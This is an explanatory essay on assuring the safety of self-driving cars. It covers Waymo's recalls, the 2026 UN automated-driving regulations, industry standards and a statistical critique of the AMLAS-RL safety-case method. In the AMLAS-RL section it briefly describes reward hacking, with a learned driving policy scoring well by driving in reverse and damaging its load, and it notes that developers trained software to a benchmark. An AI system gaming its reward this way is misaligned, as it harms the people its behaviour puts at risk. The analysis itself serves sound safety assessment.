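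The known cases are probably incomplete. A school bus camera may record a car passing the bus, but when a car briefly enters an empty closed lane at night, there may be no witness outside the company. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in the first school-bus investigation, NHTSA considered the fleet's roughly two million miles of driving a week and judged that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high". To calculate a rate, Waymo would have to publish how many stopped buses and closed lanes its cars encountered, including those they handled correctly. A comparison with people would require the same count for human drivers on the same roads.

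## Safety cases and the rules they must meet

Someone at the company had decided that each recalled software version was safe enough to release. A *safety case* sets out the reasons for such a decision. It starts with a broad claim, for example that a car is acceptably safe to carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver. It then divides that claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. One narrower claim might be that the car stays out of closed lanes. The evidence could include simulated closures, track tests with cones, and counts of the closures the fleet has encountered and entered.

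### What the UN rules require

The United Nations vehicle forum voted for Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026. The two share their technical requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, a manufacturer must run a safety management system and document a safety case for the whole driving task. It must also test the automated driving system (ADS) in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor the vehicles after deployment.

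A safety management system consists of a company's procedures for finding hazards, deciding who may accept a risk, and acting on incidents. Auditors examine these procedures as well as the vehicle. Auditing the procedures suits software that changes every few weeks, because a test result applies only to the version tested, while the procedures carry over to the next. But a company can follow its procedures and still approve a faulty release.

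Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). Under the new rules, the manufacturer largely chooses its own evidence and an assessor judges whether it is enough, whereas a conventional brake test specifies a speed and a stopping distance.

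GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a late amendment that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A company relying on a realism score like Waabi's would have to explain which manoeuvres the score covers. The amendment also covers how the ADS responds to failures, for example by using a backup system or switching off some functions.

The monitoring rules could fill some of the gaps that recalls leave. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats certain losses of driving ability within the declared operational design domain (ODD) as reportable risks. A car that entered a closed lane without hitting anything might qualify, though calculating a failure rate would still require counting the closures that cars handled correctly.

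The US carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), disputed the draft's thresholds for reporting crashes. It said the draft counted any injury needing "medical attention", which could include someone buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It also objected to using a tow as a sign of severity, since minor sensor damage can leave an automated car unable to drive. Jang's analysis of US crash reports supports the objection about tows.

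### The competent and careful driver

The draft required an ADS to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Another guidance paper, also in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes this standard as a general concept. Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they apply the standard, may combine several methods, and need not treat any one method as better than the others.

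Whether a self-driving car meets the rule can depend on the method used to assess it. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is relative to average drivers, so it does not directly show how the cars compare with a careful driver. The model of an attentive driver that Waymo used for the Santa Monica crash is closer to the wording of the rule, but its result depends on the assumed reaction time and approach speed.

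The Alliance argues that the comparison has no measurable baseline and that codifying it now could create ambiguity. It also objects to the draft's absolute requirements that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions" and that the system comply with traffic rules. A ban on causing collisions resembles a cost budget of zero in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and no finite amount of driving can show that a car has met such a budget.

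The Alliance would replace the absolute requirements with the absence of unreasonable risk. This standard allows for unavoidable crashes, but it has no agreed number either, so the Alliance's complaint about the careful driver applies to it too. Someone still has to decide how many deaths per hundred million miles, or how many entries into closed lanes, would be unreasonable.

In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed that the drafters include animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours that an ADS may encounter, but some experts asked whether the wider definition would make cars respond to insects. The group postponed the decision. Companies still have to decide how their reward functions treat animals, because a policy has no incentive to brake for an animal if hitting it carries no penalty in training.

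### When the rules take effect

The two texts follow different treaties, and neither bound manufacturers within roughly a month of the June vote. UN News had reported after the vote that the rules would enter into force in that time.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. It falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), members have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force, both on about 30 January 2027. It will not apply in countries that object or opt out in time.

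Once it is in force, a manufacturer can obtain approval in one member country and use it in others. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, calls this mutual recognition. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive an approval from abroad must also meet the competence requirements. The British representative replied that the requirements apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country's road safety may therefore depend on how well assessors in another country understood the safety case.

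The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start incorporating all or part of the regulation into national law. A member that decides it cannot do so gives written notice with the reason. The vote therefore imposed duties on governments, and manufacturers will have to comply only where a government adopts the regulation into national law.

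The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments to both texts, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The United States, Europe, Britain and China

The United States voted for the rules, but it has a different legal system for vehicle safety. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal official approves a car before it goes on sale. These standards must be objective and practicable, and a general duty to present a convincing safety case would be hard to write in that form. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency began work on performance requirements for ADSs in March 2026, and this work should lead to one or more federal standards.

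The Alliance wants to keep it out of those standards, arguing that rules about a company's internal processes do not set a minimum level of safety and depend on the judgement of whoever applies them. The Alliance suggests that documentation and reporting duties might fit better in other regulations. It still supported adopting the UN text, so its dispute is mainly about how the United States should apply that text.

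NHTSA already has a more flexible exemption process for vehicles that do not meet existing standards, such as those without a steering wheel. A manufacturer can apply for initial authorisation covering limited operation, and NHTSA can widen or change the terms as the ADS develops. This process is closer to a safety case than self-certification is, because the permission applies to a specified operation and can change with the evidence.

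For cars already on the road, NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. It received reports of 517 crashes involving ADSs between mid-June and the end of 2025. The amended reporting order also covers driver assistance. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up with companies under that order had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

The European Union requires vehicles to be approved before sale. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a manufacturer of fully automated vehicles must document that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable safety risk and must have a safety management system. The regulation came four years before the UN texts and contains many of the same requirements. The EU amended it in March 2026.

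Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. It requires the government to publish safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UN texts use nearly the same comparison. In *UN automated driving regulation*, the lawyer Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to help make it easier to deploy these vehicles in Britain.

China has gone furthest in turning the UN's work into a binding national standard with fixed dates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it published GB 44721:2026 on 30 July. The standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries, and applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had told the working party that the national rules would follow the global draft but add more detailed provisions.

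### The industry standards

Manufacturers also use voluntary standards to organise their engineering. Four are especially relevant to an ADS, and they address different ways it can be unsafe.

| Standard | Main subject | Example in a car with a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems | A hardware fault corrupts the policy's output |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as designed but are not good enough, and foreseeable misuse | The policy does not recognise a coned-off lane |
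| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles | The training scenes contain few closures at night |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous product | Nobody has checked whether remote staff can respond in time |

Under ISO 26262, engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the people involved could prevent it. A higher grade requires more rigorous development. The same hazard tends to get a higher grade in a driverless car because no driver can take over. The standard fits neural networks less well than it fits faults such as a broken sensor cable, because a network can steer into a closed lane even when every component is working.

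ISO 21448 covers that second kind of failure. Developers following it reduce the risk from conditions they know trigger dangerous behaviour and search for others. The simulated searches described earlier could supply evidence for this. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on the data, development, testing and monitoring of AI components.

UL 4600 is the only one of the four written mainly about the safety case. It has long lists of topics that developers must address in the case or justify leaving out, and it requires them to track measurements that could show an assumption is wrong. It sets no maximum crash rate, so a company can conform to it while choosing a safety target that others would consider too low.

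None of these is a standard for reinforcement learning. The UN rules are technology-neutral, so a manufacturer has to show the same level of safety whether its policy came from imitation, reinforcement learning or handwritten code. That is sensible for the final test, because a crash does the same harm however the policy was made. But neutral rules give assessors little help in deciding what to look for. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, assessors need to ask about its reward, the simulator it was trained in and any shortcuts it learned there.

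UN bodies have begun to address AI more generally. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a British delegate pointed out that several UN regulations require a functional safety assessment, but no UN framework exists for assessing AI inside a safety-critical system. The forum has since set up a working group on AI. A draft reference document, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers learned perception, planning and end-to-end driving, and groups the risks by stage, from specification to monitoring in use.

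### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which guides developers through building a safety argument for a component trained on labelled examples. They have since adapted it for reinforcement learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) present the adapted version, AMLAS-RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* and demonstrate it on a simulated two-wheel-drive vehicle that delivers goods.

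The vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random. It senses them with three sets of 16 range sensors. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step, whatever it does.

**Stage 1** sets the scope and the system's safety requirements. A hazard review found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones over a mission could put the goods at substantial risk, and that recovering a damaged vehicle would endanger staff. Together with the needs of the delivery service, this led to three requirements:

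1. The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 60 per cent.
2. It spends no longer than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone.
3. It hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 10 per cent.

**Stage 2** translates these into requirements for the learned component. For an object detector, this might mean a limit on missed pedestrians. Here the policy controls the whole vehicle, so the requirements stay the same. Imrie and colleagues mark the second and third as violations that can conflict with reaching the goal, so the engineers know where the reward will involve a trade-off.

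**Stage 3** differs most from the original method, AMLAS, in which developers specify datasets that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data by acting, so Imrie and colleagues apply these four properties to the simulator and the way training explores it. Accuracy, for example, means that the simulator reproduces the real dynamics. The developers then write a training plan and an internal test plan. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers may not see.

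**Stage 4** is training. The reward is the reduction in distance to the goal, minus 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for each collision. As written, the paper's formula subtracts negative costs, which would reward the vehicle for crashing, but the text makes clear that penalties were intended. The developers planned an initial 500 practice runs and then tested the policy in 1,000 trials.

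**Stage 5** is independent verification. The second team ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It used another 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour, which it analysed with a program called PRISM. The formulas for this step swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the table follows the formulas' evident meaning.

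| Test | Reached goal | Hit obstacle | Average steps in unsafe zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 10% | At most 20 in each mission |
| Developers' 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 7.56% | 15.94 |
| 500 random trials | 60.8% | 5.4% | 15.51 |
| 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 7.6% | 23.48 |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 5.8% | 17.52 |

Imrie and colleagues accepted that the general results met all three requirements, but judged that the vehicle failed the first and second when it started near the obstacle. They advised returning to Stage 3.

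**Stage 6** would test the policy as part of the complete delivery system. Because the vehicle failed verification, the paper only describes what this would involve. Developers would log sequences of behaviour that led to a fault, and might add a shield that replaces unsafe actions. They would also look for reward hacking. For example, a vehicle that learned to drive everywhere in reverse might score well but damage its load.

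### Does the evidence meet the requirements?

The developers' 60.2 per cent is above the requirement, but the requirement concerns the true probability, and 1,000 trials measure that only approximately. The one-sided 95 per cent lower limit is

0.602 − 1.645 × √(0.602 × 0.398 / 1,000) = 0.577.

The trials therefore cannot rule out a true success rate as low as about 57.7 per cent. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59 per cent would score 60 per cent or more in about 27 per cent of such tests. To show a rate of at least 60 per cent with this confidence, the vehicle would have needed about 626 successes instead of 602. If its true rate is 60.2 per cent, distinguishing that from 60 per cent would take roughly 160,000 trials.

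The later tests are inconclusive. Adding the 500 random trials gives 906 successes in 1,500, with a lower limit of 58.3 per cent. PRISM calculates exact probabilities for a given model, but the verification team estimated this model from simulated trials. Even if PRISM's figure of 60.4 per cent were as reliable as a direct count over all 5,000 trials, the lower limit would be 59.3 per cent.

The second requirement has a different problem, because an average cannot show that every mission stays within a limit. If seven missions in ten spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the other three spent 41.5 on average, the overall average would be about 15.9, but three missions in ten would have far exceeded the limit. With the average the developers reported, as many as three quarters of missions could have spent 21 steps or more in these zones. The developers recorded the time for each trial, so they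 could have reported the share of trials above 20 steps. The model checking also gives only an average, but adding a counter for unsafe steps to the model would let PRISM calculate the chance of exceeding the limit.

The evidence for the third requirement is better. A collision rate of 7.56 per cent in 1,000 trials has an upper limit of about 8.9 per cent, which is below the 10 per cent allowed. Either the rate or the number of trials must be slightly wrong, though, because 7.56 per cent of 1,000 is 75.6 collisions. The car collided in 19 of the 250 trials that started near the obstacle. The upper limit there is slightly above 10 per cent, so that test did not show that the requirement was met for such starts.

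The failed test is also less conclusive than it looks. A vehicle with a true success rate of 60 per cent would reach the goal in 144 or fewer of 250 trials more than a fifth of the time. The failure on unsafe zones is clear, however, because an average of 23.48 steps means at least some missions exceeded 20. Imrie and colleagues were right to send the vehicle back, mainly because it failed the second requirement.

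The figures also suggest a fault that the requirements barely cover. About 60 per cent of the developers' missions succeeded and 8 per cent ended in a collision, so about 32 per cent ran out of energy. Yet successful missions finished with an average of 161 of the 250 units of energy left, so too small a starting supply is unlikely to explain so many failures. The vehicle may have become stuck or circled hazards it would not pass, and a recording of the unfinished missions would show which.

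All this evidence comes from the Safety-Gymnasium simulator. Imrie and colleagues say it captures the vehicle's dynamics and surroundings perfectly, which is possible only because the vehicle is itself simulated. For their planned demonstration with a physical robot, they would have to argue that the simulator is accurate enough. The targets are also illustrative. AMLAS-RL assumes that the system's requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case, so a 10 per cent collision rate would be acceptable if the earlier analysis had allowed it.

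### A model car and a robotaxi fleet

Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) built a safety case for the QCar, a small physical model car that Quanser makes for teaching and research. As Imrie and colleagues describe it, the case covers a component trained by reinforcement learning and combines AMLAS with SMIRK, a published safety case for a pedestrian-braking system. The QCar case includes a hazard analysis, safety requirements and validation of the deployed component.

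The Quanser team applied only three stages of AMLAS, and only after the component existed. Their work has the advantage of using real hardware, but requirements written after training are easier to fit to what the policy can already do. In AMLAS-RL, the developers set the 60 per cent target first, so a result of 57.6 per cent counts against the vehicle.

Waymo has a larger problem, because it must repeatedly approve new software for thousands of cars. In 2025 the company published twelve acceptance criteria for deciding whether a release is free of unreasonable risk. They include system safety, cybersecurity, collision-avoidance tests, predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and interactions with vulnerable road users. Another criterion covers impeded progress, so a release cannot pass just by stopping the car in every uncertain situation. Waymo also reviews risks that appear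 once the cars are on the road.

Using several criteria prevents one kind of trade-off found in driving scores. In CARLA's formula, completing more of the route can make up for a collision. If a vehicle has to meet a separate standard on each criterion, a low overall crash rate cannot make up for poor behaviour around cyclists. How strict this is depends on the thresholds. Waymo has not published these along with results for each release, so outsiders cannot check a Waymo release the way they can check that 602 successes are too few for the delivery vehicle.

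People use the criteria to decide on a release. Engineers assess the release against them, and senior staff responsible for safety and other parts of the company weigh the results. Waymo's recall filings show that a company committee and a safety board also review problems after release.

These filings also show the limits of approval before release. Waymo released the software behind the school-bus recall in August 2025, three months after publishing its criteria. If the software went through that process, either the tests did not include the relevant situation or the reviewers did not recognise the fault. The criteria covered traffic-rule compliance, but the evidence used to assess it was inadequate.

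| | Delivery vehicle in AMLAS-RL | Quanser model car | Waymo's releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the case covers | Learned policy | Learned component on a physical car | Whole ADS and its operation |
| When the requirements came | Before training | After development | Before each release decision |
| Who checks | Separate verification team | The researchers | Company reviewers and senior staff |
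| Result | Sent back after verification | Case completed | Releases approved, some later recalled |

### Do safety cases expose weak evidence?

Supporters of safety cases argue that writing down each claim makes missing evidence visible. The delivery vehicle is a small example. Its general results looked acceptable, and a developer could have reported only those. But a second team had to look for dangerous conditions, so it found that the vehicle did worse near the obstacle. Because the argument was published, readers could also see that an average had been used in place of a limit on each mission.

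Critics answer that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes this argument and recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

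A robotaxi company faces a similar temptation to approve its next release, because it has already paid for the fleet and announced the next city. Reviewers could treat the company's good crash record as proof that the release is safe, although the record comes from earlier software. The Alliance, which represents the industry, says that third-party review does not remove the subjectivity of process rules. An outside assessor has less to gain from approval, but still has to judge evidence that the manufacturer selected.

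The alternatives to a safety case also have weaknesses. The result of a fixed test with a pass mark is harder to dispute, but developers can train their software for the test, as they did with CARLA's driving score. Waiting for crash statistics means exposing people to the software before judging its safety. Phil Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, was in effect asking for a fuller safety argument when he criticised Waymo's quick fixes.

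Whether a safety case exposes weak evidence therefore depends largely on whether a bad result can stop the release. Writing the thresholds before testing helps, as does giving the verification team its own plan. Even these precautions can fail when developers keep trying. Suppose they train five versions of the delivery vehicle, each with a true success rate of 59 per cent, and submit each for 500 trials. One version has about a 34 per cent chance of scoring at least 60 per cent by luck. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

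1 − 0.66⁵ ≈ 0.87.

The developers would then have a version that passed and a complete record of the process, but the version would be no safer. Under AMLAS-RL, developers return to earlier stages after a failure, so the method needs a rule for repeated attempts. The verification team could require a higher score after each failed attempt, or run a much larger final test on the chosen version. The safety case should also list the versions that failed. Waymo has not published how many release candidates its reviewers have rejected, or how often a candidate passed on a later attempt after changes.

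The UN rules leave much of this to assessors, and the guidance for them is still developing. In October 2026, NHTSA submitted a paper to the UN drafting group listing possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Waymo's cars were entering closed freeway lanes again that month. A useful chapter on work zones would specify how many closures a fleet must have encountered, how varied they must have been, and how many entries into closed lanes would be enough to withhold approval.
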